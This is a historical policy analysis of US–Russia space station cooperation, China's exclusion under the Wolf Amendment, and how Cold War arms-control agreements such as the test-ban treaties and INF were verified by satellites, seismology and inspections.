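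Washington also agreed to pay Russia $400 million over four years for its part in the early work. The lead American negotiator, Lynn Davis, had said in July that the United States was not compensating Russia for the lost Indian contract, but the sum was larger than the whole contract. *Russia's selfish volte face* (India Environment Portal, 1993) reports that Koptev told parliament American goodwill was worth about $600 million to Russia, compared with $350 million from India.

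Russia made a concession in return for American offers, as it would if Washington had leverage, but it is less clear how much the station itself contributed. In April, Yeltsin had already offered to supply India with engines but not the technology, which was close to the final terms, and he asked for launches in return. The threat of sanctions accompanied every American offer, and the new sanctions would also have shut Russia out of the launch market. The station probably helped Yeltsin to accept the wider commitment on missile exports and defend it at home, but Washington combined it with launches and the threat of sanctions, so the notes cannot show what any of them would have achieved alone.

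Conditions in 1993 also favoured a bargain. Russia was poor, its government wanted Western support, and the rivalry had largely ended before the talks began. The United States wanted Russian help with the station for its own reasons, so it gave up little by making the offer. A year after surviving by one vote, the station, now with Russia as a partner, won its House vote by more than a hundred.

### What the concession was worth

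Russia gave up an export but accepted no new limit on its own missiles or its activities in space, and part of the export had already gone to India. Glavkosmos claimed in July to have completed about 80 per cent of the technology transfer and said it would continue until the government ordered otherwise, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*. Davis said that no serious transfer had taken place, and an American diplomat told the newspaper that India could not finish the engines without the rest. Both sides had a reason for their claims, since Glavkosmos wanted cancellation to look pointless and the American officials wanted it to look timely.

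Under the revised contract, India bought seven finished engines without the technology, though The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reported that some Indian scientists said they had received the engine drawings. FlightGlobal reported that India sped up work on its own engine. An Indian rocket first flew successfully with an Indian cryogenic engine in January 2014. Even allowing for other causes of delay, the bargain seems to have slowed India by years, but it didn't stop India from mastering the technology.

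Russia's promise to follow the missile regime's guidelines was the larger gain because it covered later sales to any buyer. Russia became a full member of the regime in 1995. Ruslan Khasbulatov, the chairman of parliament, said scrapping the Indian contract would be a "national disgrace", and an opposition bloc accused Yeltsin of trading Russian interests for American political support. The concession therefore depended heavily on one president and on officials who expected to profit from it.

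### Keeping rocket engineers employed

Washington's second security aim was to keep Soviet weapons expertise from spreading. As the Soviet Union collapsed, American intelligence warned that governments trying to build nuclear weapons might hire its scientists, including specialists in missiles and rocket engines. Paying those scientists for civilian work would give them a reason to stay in Russia. The George H. W. Bush administration was already using this argument in 1992, before it was applied to the space station.

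The work began with flights to Mir. The December 1993 agreement provided for up to ten Shuttle flights there and for American astronauts to spend a total of 24 months aboard, according to AIP's *Agreement on U.S.-Russian Space Cooperation Signed* (1993). Seven Americans lived on Mir between 1995 and 1998, and by 1998 NASA had paid Russia about $800 million under several contracts. American companies, especially Lockheed, which sold launches on Russia's Proton rocket, added much more through commercial deals.

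In December 2000 Logsdon and Millar gathered specialists on Russia and American security policy to judge the results of the partnership. Most thought it had encouraged Russian space companies to behave better on exports. The Russian Space Agency had set up its own export-control department and had turned down a contract with Taiwan. One participant saw a clear difference between companies that worked with the United States and those that did not. The second group had often looked for customers in countries that worried Washington.

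That comparison is weaker than it looks because American money went to Russia's strongest companies, which had the least need for Iranian or Iraqi money. NASA also paid for the assessment, and one of its ten contributors, Rose Gottemoeller, had helped design the policy at the White House in 1993. One sceptical contributor thought the effect on proliferation was "hardly significant", since the programme could reach only a small part of the Russian rocket community and the basic technology of ballistic missiles was fifty years old. Another suspected that Russian officials had exaggerated the danger of scientists leaving to attract Western money.

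Some participants feared that American payments might also help the Russian military. The payments kept suppliers used by both the defence ministry and the space agency in business, and the two were planning to share the cost of satellites that could serve both. Others answered that a collapsing Russian space industry would be more dangerous, because Russia's early-warning system was already decaying and might mistake something harmless for an attack.

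Logsdon and Millar summed up the discussion in the phrase "The broader the context, the less the impact." Nearly everyone saw significant effects inside the Russian space industry, but most saw much less effect on Russian foreign policy as a whole. By then Russia had quarrelled with the United States over NATO enlargement, the bombing of Yugoslavia and missile defence, and the joint station had settled none of these disputes.

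### Iran and the reversal of leverage

Reports in 1996 called Russia's export promise into question. They described Russian organisations supplying Iran with missile guidance and engine technology, materials and training. In early 1998 the director of the CIA told senators that Russian help had moved the Iranian missile programme ahead of earlier estimates. Clinton vetoed a bill that would have forced him to impose sanctions, then chose to sanction seven Russian organisations. Iran test-fired its medium-range Shahab-3 missile that summer.

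Congress now tried to use the station to put pressure on Russia. The Iran Nonproliferation Act, which both houses passed unanimously and Clinton signed in March 2000, restricted payments to Russia for the station. According to *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station* (Squassoni and Smith, 2005), a study for Congress, NASA could not make such payments unless the president certified that Russian policy opposed weapons transfers to Iran, that Russia was making a sustained effort to prevent them, and that its space agency and the bodies under it had made none for at least a year. The law allowed a few exceptions, including payments to prevent an imminent danger to the crew.

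The law gave the Russian Space Agency a reason to argue for stricter controls, as the law's supporters pointed out. But the agency could not earn the certificate through its own good behaviour alone, because the conditions also covered the defence and atomic energy ministries, which it did not control. One specialist whom Logsdon and Millar consulted warned in 2000 that punishing the station's contractors for other people's exports would backfire.

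No president ever made the certification. Russia improved its export laws over the next few years, and the State Department credited this in general terms to cooperation with the United States, but the CIA reported that Russian organisations were still helping Iran's missile programme in 2003. The Shahab-3 took longer to enter service than analysts had predicted in 1998, though Squassoni and Smith left open whether the law contributed to the delay.

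Meanwhile the United States was becoming dependent on Russia. A space station needs a docked spacecraft in which the crew can escape, and the Shuttle could not stay in orbit long enough to serve as one. NASA had planned its own escape craft, but the George W. Bush administration cancelled it because of rising costs. The Shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing its crew, and for more than two years afterwards only Soyuz could carry people to the station. Russia had agreed in 1996 to provide 11 Soyuz flights without charge. It launched the last of them in October 2005, and the craft was due home in April 2006. After that, an American could stay on the station between Shuttle visits only if NASA bought a Soyuz seat, which the Iran law prohibited.

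In *The International Space Station and the Iran Nonproliferation Act (INA)*, Smith and Squassoni (2005) called this a "classic policy dilemma" because the State Department believed Russian missile transfers were continuing. Congress considered several solutions, including building Soyuz craft in the United States under licence. In November 2005 it let NASA buy what it needed from Russia until the start of 2012. To balance this concession, it extended the law's penalties to transfers involving Syria.

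The exemption soon needed renewal. Bush had decided to retire the Shuttle in 2010, and NASA's administrator told Congress in April 2008 that Russia needed 36 months to build a Soyuz, so NASA had to order that year. In August Russia fought a war with Georgia. *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (Behrens and Nikitin, 2008) records that Bush withdrew an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation with Russia from Congress on 8 September, then signed a law on 30 September extending NASA's exemption to July 2016. The United States could suspend the nuclear agreement because it did not yet depend on that cooperation, but it could not do without Soyuz.

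In 1993 Russia wanted money and a place in the space station project, and the United States could withhold both. By 2005 the United States had invested heavily in the station and needed Russia to keep its astronauts there. NASA eventually paid more than $80 million for a single seat on a Russian spacecraft. The partnership still gave one side leverage over the other, but American decisions about spacecraft had shifted that leverage to Russia.

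### Russian conduct after 2014

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. A few weeks later NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. The United States sanctioned Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for space, who suggested that the Americans send their astronauts up by trampoline. The United States depended on Soyuz until May 2020, when SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts to the station.

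During those years Russia resumed work on anti-satellite weapons, after being largely inactive in the field since the Cold War. It repeatedly tested a ground-launched missile called Nudol, at first without hitting anything in orbit. American commanders also accused Russia of firing a projectile from a satellite in July 2020, but Russia said it was only inspecting its own equipment.

On 15 November 2021 a Russian missile destroyed Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet satellite orbiting a little higher than the station, and left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The station's crew of four Americans, two Russians and a German closed hatches and sheltered in their docked spacecraft as the station passed through the debris. Russia's defence ministry insisted the crew had been in no danger.

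Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test is the strongest evidence against the view that a joint project restrains its partners' armed forces. Russia had spent more than two decades building and running the International Space Station, two of its own cosmonauts were aboard, and it could have fired at an empty point in space, as it had before. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, suggested that the Russian space agency had not known about the test. If he was right, the officials who had a stake in the partnership had no say over the weapon, just as the engineers on the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz mission had been kept away from military matters.

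Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In the first hours, according to the United States and its allies, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a commercial satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency, asked who would prevent the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. The European Space Agency broke off a joint Mars mission with Russia. Yet in late March an American astronaut, Mark Vande Hei, came home on a Soyuz with two cosmonauts as planned, and in July NASA and the Russian agency agreed to exchange seats without payment, so that each country would always have someone aboard to run its part of the station. The same month, the Russian agency published photographs of cosmonauts on the station holding the flags of the two breakaway Ukrainian regions that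 Russia was fighting to control. NASA rebuked Russia but continued with the seat exchange.

In February 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a new anti-satellite weapon, and officials later said that it would carry a nuclear device into orbit. Such a weapon could damage satellites indiscriminately over a wide region, including Russia's own. Placing it in orbit would break the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Russia denied the charge and in April vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Washington has not published its intelligence, so outsiders cannot judge how far the project has gone.

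Russia and the United States are still extending their partnership. In July 2026 the head of the Russian space agency, Dmitry Bakanov, announced that the two countries would operate the station together through 2030 (The Moscow Times, *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030*, 2026). In October he said that they had extended the seat exchange to 2030 at the Americans' request, and a Russian deputy prime minister said that Moscow was discussing 2032 with its partners (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026). In November a NASA spokesman confirmed the exchange and saw no technical obstacle to running the station after 2030, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva (2026).

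The space station's long survival counts against a simple version of accompaniment, because the station kept running when relations worsened and most other cooperation shrank. This fits the economist Stephen Roach's point that neither side can run the station alone. That mutual dependence also protected Russia, which kept its place in the partnership despite invading Ukraine twice, testing an anti-satellite weapon and threatening its partners.

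### China outside the partnership

China never belonged to the station partnership, so it is the natural comparison. It began its crewed programme in 1992 and first put a person in orbit in 2003. On 11 January 2007 it destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, producing more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris, the most from any single event. That October a Chinese vice-minister said that China hoped to join the station. The United States did not take up the idea, so it never learned what China might have given in return.

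In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which stops NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special approval from Congress. Congress has renewed it in NASA's annual budget, but Americans and Chinese can still meet in multilateral bodies. China has no equivalent law, as The Space Review's *Space isn't all about the "race"* points out, and has offered to share its samples of lunar rock and soil.

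| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Work with NASA | Station partner since 1993 | Outside the partnership; little bilateral work since 2011 |
| Crewed station | Runs part of the International Space Station | Completed its own, Tiangong, in 2022 |
| Destroyed one of its own satellites | November 2021 | January 2007 |
| Military reorganisation | Merged its air and space forces in 2015 | Created a force for space, cyber and electronic warfare in 2015 |
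| Lunar plans | Joined the Chinese-led base | Leads a base separate from the American one |

China's military use of space grew quickly after 2011. It had fewer than a hundred satellites then and more than a thousand by 2025, and the US Space Force estimated that about half could support intelligence gathering. Those satellites can help China find and track American ships in the Pacific, much as Soviet satellites did when President Ford ordered an anti-satellite weapon in 1977. American officials say China also kept testing the type of missile it had used to destroy a satellite in 2007, but it has not destroyed another. By that narrow measure, China has behaved better than Russia since 2011, without any joint project with NASA. Foreign criticism after 2007 and the danger of debris to its own growing fleet probably explain its restraint.

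### For and against the amendment

Supporters of the amendment argue that because China's crewed space programme reports to its military, anything China learns through collaboration could help its armed forces. In the CSIS essay, Swope agrees with this concern but still argues for a joint project on astronaut safety. China is also much better able to use what it learns than Russia was in the 1990s, because it has more money and a larger industry. This argument has some historical support. Participants in the 2000 workshop noted that China's Shenzhou spacecraft was plainly an upgrade of Soyuz, and one saw it as a sign of how much technology could pass from Russia to China without Washington noticing. Russia was then a station partner under American export rules, so including it in the project did not prevent its technology from reaching China.

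Dan Hart, writing for the Atlantic Council, wants Congress to repeal the Wolf Amendment because he thinks it has hindered useful exchanges without slowing China's space programme. China built the Tiangong space station without NASA, so the amendment did not stop the programme. It is harder to say whether the amendment delayed it, since neither Hart nor the amendment's defenders estimate how fast China would have moved with American help.

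In the 1993 bargain, Washington told Moscow what it had to do to gain access, and Yeltsin could do it within weeks. The Wolf Amendment contains no comparable demand about weapons, so Beijing has little to gain from changing its conduct. Congress could add one. But Russia needed the money and the prestige in 1993, while China now has its own station and its own partners for a lunar base. An American offer that might have interested Beijing in 2007 would probably achieve much less today.

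### Why the comparison cannot settle the question

The evidence does not show that exclusion made China more dangerous, or that partnership with China would have been useless because it did so little to change Russia's military behaviour. China's 2007 anti-satellite test came four years before the Wolf Amendment, so the amendment cannot have caused it, although China was already outside the space station. Washington shut China out partly because it feared the Chinese military, so China's military growth helped to cause the exclusion, and the two would appear together even if exclusion had no effect.

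The two countries also differ in ways that would matter more to their military behaviour than a space station. China's economy grew enormously after 1993, while Russia spent much of the 1990s in crisis. China had a reason to build satellites that could track American forces near Taiwan whether or not its astronauts visited an American laboratory. Russia entered the partnership with a large Soviet arsenal and later fell out with the United States over Europe.

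There is no fair test of whether partnership restrains a rising power, because no rising power has been a partner and Washington did not admit China in 2007. Russia's case shows only that a country can share a space station with the United States for a quarter of a century and still test weapons that endanger the station, so membership alone would not have guaranteed Chinese restraint. Membership might still have given American officials better knowledge of the people running China's programme, or a bargain over a specific export or test like the one they struck with Yeltsin.

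## Which agreements did restrain weapons, and how were they checked?

The United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their weapons without help from joint spaceflight. Between 1963 and 1987 they signed agreements that dealt directly with weapons tests, missiles or the conduct of their armed forces. For most of these agreements, each side could check whether the other was complying.

| Signed | Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked |
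|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | Air sampling and other remote sensors |
| 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | Nuclear weapons in orbit; military bases on the Moon | Tracking from the ground, with no right to inspect satellites |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Missile defences | Satellites |
| 1972 | SALT I interim agreement | Launchers for long-range missiles, for five years | Satellites |
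| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Dangerous manoeuvres, but no weapons | Crews' own observations and yearly meetings |
| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT) | Seismometers, and later joint measurements |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Declarations, satellites and inspectors on site |

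### Tests in the air and weapons in orbit

Nuclear tests in the atmosphere were the easiest to ban because nobody could hide them. They scatter radioactive particles that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away. An underground test mainly produces a tremor, which seismologists in the early 1960s could not always tell from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year, the Americans wanted at least seven, and in July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

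Both sides also had a reason to stop testing in space. In July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The Earth's magnetic field trapped some of the radiation, which damaged several satellites, including Britain's first.

The treaty ended fallout from American and Soviet tests but did not stop the weapons work. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), a memoir by a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gives totals of 1,054 American and 715 Soviet tests. Each country conducted more than half its tests after signing.

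In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the two countries promised not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. Neither could look inside the other's satellites to check. Both accepted the ban because a bomb in orbit was a poor weapon. It passed over its target only at certain times, it was harder to aim than a missile, and the other side could track it.

The Soviet armed forces still found a way around the ban. They tested and then deployed a missile that put its warhead on a low orbital path and brought it down before it completed an orbit. For that reason, the American government decided in 1967 that the tests did not break the treaty. The treaty also left states free to attack satellites with ordinary explosives, as Soviet interceptors did in tests from 1968. Neither government gave up much that it wanted, so the treaty's long record of compliance is weak evidence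 of restraint.

### Counting silos from orbit

Limits on long-range missiles were harder to check because the Soviet Union would not let foreign inspectors near its bases. The United States had built spy satellites to find targets and guard against surprise attack, but they also made these limits possible.

From August 1960, American Corona satellites photographed the Soviet Union and dropped the film in capsules, which aircraft caught in mid-air. According to *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023), the CIA expected in February 1960 that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles by 1961. A month after the first successful Corona flight, the CIA had used the pictures to lower its estimate to 10 to 25. The Soviet Union at first argued that the satellites were illegal, but dropped its protests in 1963, once it had its own reconnaissance satellites.

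By 1972 each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. These deep, concrete-lined shafts take so long to dig that a satellite passes overhead many times during construction. SALT I therefore froze the number of launchers, meaning silos and the missile tubes on submarines. It did not limit warheads, partly because photographs could not show how many each missile carried.

The ABM Treaty limited each side to two defensive sites with 100 interceptor missiles each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The reasoning was that if one country could shoot down incoming missiles, its rival would build more of them. Each side could check this limit by satellite too, because the defences needed enormous radars that took years to build.

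Both agreements provided that each side would check the other by "national technical means", and that neither would interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide its weapons from them. Neither text mentions satellites, because both governments still kept theirs secret. Muszyński-Sulima quotes Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, explaining the phrase at the National War College: "There will be no misunderstanding between Washington and Moscow what is meant."

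The two governments also set up a commission to hear complaints in private. In the 1970s the Soviets objected that shelters hid American silos from view during repairs, and the Americans eventually removed the shelters. In 1983 an American satellite found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied for six years that the radar was a violation, until a change of policy there led it to admit the breach and tear the radar down.

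Muszyński-Sulima argues that the satellites made limits checkable and cooled the arms race. Helms's address directly supports the first claim, calling mutual spying from space "crucial" to a major arms treaty. The second claim is weaker. As evidence that the American arsenal was shrinking, the article notes that the United States went from 860 intercontinental missiles and 1,100 bombers in 1964 to 935 missiles and 800 bombers a year later. But the total fell only because there were fewer bombers, while the number of missiles rose. Knowing the size of the Soviet force did not stop either country from building.

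The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The two countries only had to leave each other's satellites alone, and did not have to share any equipment or pictures.

### Rules for warships

During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft shadowed and harassed one another, and some ships collided. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, during the Moscow summit.

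According to Kissinger's briefing for Nixon, the navies agreed to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, refrain from certain kinds of harassment and simulated attack, and not interfere with manoeuvres such as carrier operations. The Soviets had wanted exact minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the Americans preferred general wording about "prudence and caution", and the agreement contained no fixed distances.

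American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review the incidents, largely out of public view. Serious incidents became rarer but did not stop. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right of passage.

The agreement worked because captains on both sides wanted to avoid collisions, and because the victim of a breach always witnessed it. It didn't require either navy to give up any ships or missiles, and the Soviet fleet kept growing.

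### Why a legal test could look like a violation

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, more than 11 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve the treaty for 16 years, partly because critics doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In the 1980s the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

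Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the size of the waves it sends through the Earth. They measure a magnitude, *m*, and relate it to the yield in kilotons, *Y*, with a formula of the form *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*. To find *a* and *b*, they need explosions whose yields they already know, and many of those had taken place in Nevada. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give these formulas for explosions in hard rock:

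- Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*
- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a Soviet test exactly at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get a yield logarithm of (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or 2.67, and conclude that the yield was about 470 kilotons.

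A 150-kiloton test in Nevada would have a magnitude of only 5.68, which is 0.4 lower than at the other site. Magnitude is logarithmic, so with a slope of 0.75 at both sites, this gap multiplies the apparent yield by 10 to the power of 0.4 ÷ 0.75, or about 3.4. A legal 150-kiloton test at the other site therefore looks like one of about 510 kilotons.

The cause is geological. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the Soviet site is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves strongly. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explained the same bias in *Physics Today*.

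American officials knew about the bias and corrected for it, but they and the seismologists disagreed about how much to subtract. If the true gap was 0.4 and an analyst subtracted only 0.2, a legal test could still look like one of nearly 280 kilotons.

Every estimate also had a random error. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the government put its accuracy at a factor of two, meaning that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lay between half and twice the estimate. A government planning to cheat could not know in advance which way the error would fall, although critics saw the error as room to cheat. With that accuracy, a 300-kiloton test would have about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to be within the limit. The chance that two such tests would both appear to be within it would be about 1 in 1,600 if the errors were independent.

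By the office's count, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number appeared to break the limit. If a country often tests at the limit, about half of the estimates for those tests will be slightly above it. Statistical studies, including one by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviets were observing the limit.

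### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the two countries' nuclear test sites. American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan by July. They arrived during a halt in Soviet testing that Gorbachev had declared the previous August.

In September 1987 the two sides set off three chemical explosions, of 9, 20 and 9 tons, which the stations recorded. These were thousands of times smaller than a test at the 150-kiloton limit, and far too small to settle the dispute over it. But they let scientists measure explosions whose size both sides knew. One of the 10-ton-class explosions showed up clearly on a recording made 255 kilometres away, alongside the waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand.

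Khalturin and colleagues list magnitudes of about 3.1 for both 9-ton explosions but only 2.7 for the 20-ton one, which burst through the surface. An explosion's signal depends on how well it pushes against solid rock, so a government might hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. This could make the low-frequency waves 70 times weaker than normal. High-frequency waves would weaken by a factor of only 7 to 10, but they fade with distance, so seismologists would need stations inside the country to detect them reliably.

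The Office of Technology Assessment judged that networks outside the Soviet Union could already detect tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence. Below that level, monitors would need stations on Soviet territory and rules about large industrial explosions. Experts disagreed about how much a few stations in Kazakhstan could reveal about the rest of the Soviet Union. Politics also limited the experiment. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the tests.

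### Measuring the same explosion

In December 1987, the two governments agreed to each measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each explosion had to be between 100 and 150 kilotons.

The American method, called CORRTEX, measured a bomb's yield from the speed of its underground shock wave rather than from seismic waves. Engineers drilled a second hole next to the one that held the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up and shortened its electrical path. Instruments at the surface recorded how fast the path shortened, which gave the speed of the shock wave.

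With an independent measurement of yield, seismologists could calculate the constant *a* for the Soviet site. If the cable measured 130 kilotons, for example, and distant seismometers recorded a magnitude of 6.04, then *a* would be 6.04 − 0.75 × log₁₀ 130, or about 4.45. Seismologists could then use the corrected formula to estimate the yields of earlier and later tests in the same kind of rock.

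The experiment confirmed the bias. Seismologists already had good evidence of it, including estimates from a different type of wave, which put the seven largest Soviet tests through 1982 close to 150 kilotons. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of some past tests. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* reports that adding these figures hardly changed the formula seismologists had derived without them. The paper gives a slightly different formula for the site, 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀ *Y*, so some uncertainty about the constants remained.

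The joint measurement gave politicians a yield that did not depend on a contested correction. The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX for every test above 50 kilotons, which would have put foreign crews at the test site each time. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that one or two calibration explosions could make seismic methods about as accurate, to within a factor of about 1.3. The two governments signed a protocol in June 1990 that provided for both methods. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 that September, and it came into force in December, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

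### A warhead at sea and inspectors at the factory gate

The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy worked together again in July 1989, this time on detecting a warhead. Moscow wanted limits on nuclear cruise missiles carried by ships, but the US Navy opposed them, arguing that nobody could reliably tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one.

American scientists boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea and placed a radiation detector on a launch tube that held a nuclear-armed missile. The instrument detected both uranium and plutonium from the characteristic energies of their gamma rays. Soviet scientists tested their own instruments, including a neutron detector on a helicopter that detected the warhead from tens of metres away.

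The test was easier than a real inspection because the scientists knew where the warhead was and nobody had tried to shield it. A detailed gamma-ray reading can also reveal something about a warhead's design, which would give both navies a reason to refuse one. The two governments did not adopt the method for these missiles. Alongside the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, they only declared how many they planned to deploy. Later that year, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced that their ships would stop carrying such missiles, with no inspections to confirm it.

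Under the INF Treaty of December 1987, each state reported the number, type and location of its missiles, and the other checked the reports with satellites and visits that mostly involved simple measurements (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed, 2,692 of them by mid-1991.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept a permanent watch on one factory in the other's country. American inspectors were stationed outside the gate of the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made a permitted long-range missile with a similar-looking first stage. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

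The United States first demanded the right to inspect anywhere at short notice. When the Soviet Union indicated in 1987 that it might agree, American officials too became alarmed at what foreign inspectors might see at intelligence sites and private factories, and they scaled the demand back.

### Did the experiments move the treaties?

Gorbachev changed policy before the experiments. He stopped Soviet testing in August 1985, and in January 1986 he announced that he would accept inspections on Soviet territory. The environmental group got its agreement four months later. In September 1986 the Soviet Union also agreed to let foreign inspectors observe large military exercises in Europe. Soviet negotiators had accepted the idea of foreign instruments on Soviet soil even earlier, when they agreed in principle to ten seismic stations during talks on a complete test ban between 1977 and 1980.

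There is no record of a connection between the seismic stations and the INF Treaty either. Gorbachev cleared the way for that treaty by dropping his condition about American missile defences, a decision unrelated to seismology.

The experiments had a stronger influence on the testing treaty. The Senate had held it up over a question about measurement, which the Joint Verification Experiment helped to answer. The order of events is also consistent with this influence, since the joint measurement came before the protocol, and the protocol before the Senate's vote. But the governments had designed the experiment to finish a treaty they both already wanted, so the agreement was not a spillover from cooperation.

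The private project in Kazakhstan may have helped by putting pressure on Washington. In August 1986, weeks after the recordings began, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding tests above one kiloton if the Soviets also held back, but it dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit that October. Reagan did not get the idea of joint measurement from the project, since he invited Soviet scientists to watch CORRTEX in Nevada in March, before the environmental group signed its agreement. The project probably made it harder for opponents of a test ban to argue that Moscow would never admit American instruments.

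Baker suggests that early verification work can also help because practice in checking makes more checking acceptable. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before they let each other inspect the long-range missiles they valued more. The strongest systems also have no known major failures, and they detected the few serious violations that became public, though others may have gone undetected. The claim that practice helps is narrower and better supported than the idea that shared projects make rivals trust each other.

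### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

The United States tried a similar exchange with China in the 1990s. American weapons scientists had been in contact with their Chinese counterparts since 1979, and a former Los Alamos director, Harold Agnew, had visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. In July 1994 the State Department asked the Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, to set up a formal programme on arms control and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

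*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes an exchange between American and Chinese laboratories. Prindle was the project manager at the Sandia laboratory. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Officials from six American agencies oversaw the exchange, and the United States sent no money to China. In August 1997, American scientists held a workshop in Beijing on controlling nuclear exports, and 18 Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours to attend.

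In mid-1998, at a laboratory near Beijing, the Chinese and Americans demonstrated a system for protecting nuclear material from theft. The Chinese provided the site, the nuclear material and the measuring equipment. The Americans provided sensors, an alarm display and software to track the material.

The exchange also involved the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the joint projects cannot have persuaded China to sign it, because China signed in September 1996 and the projects began in 1997. China seems to have decided well before it signed. In March 1994 Du Xiangwan, a leading Chinese weapons scientist, told Hecker that China would certainly sign, but only after a few more tests. On 7 October 1994, while Hecker was visiting the weapons academy in Sichuan, China carried out one of those tests at Lop Nur without telling him. The test helped China develop smaller warheads.

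Earlier contacts may have made signing easier. Chinese scientists told Hecker's group in 1994 that they planned to maintain their weapons without testing in much the same way as the Americans. But they had also followed published American, Russian and French work, so it is hard to say how much of their approach came from the visits.

Seismic calibration is sensitive because it can help outsiders estimate the yields of a country's past nuclear tests. In 1996 the United States proposed a joint study with China of tremors from mining explosions in both countries, which would help test-ban monitors tell them from nuclear tests. According to Prindle, the institute that had run China's tests declined for this reason. The formulas above show that its worry was reasonable, because once outsiders know how strongly the rock around a test site carries waves, they can use old recordings to estimate every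 earlier test there more accurately.

The exchange ended because of an investigation that began with satellite launches. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had helped China improve its rockets while using them to launch American satellites. That autumn the committee turned to suspected spying at the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese source had given the CIA documents with details of the W-88, an advanced American warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs.

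Some of the alarm was justified. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the damage for the CIA director, found that China had obtained classified information through espionage and had probably used it to speed up its own weapon designs. But the panel saw no sign that the information had yet changed the weapons China deployed, and it urged the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts before cutting them off. Scholars at Stanford faulted the Cox Report for factual errors and unwarranted conclusions.

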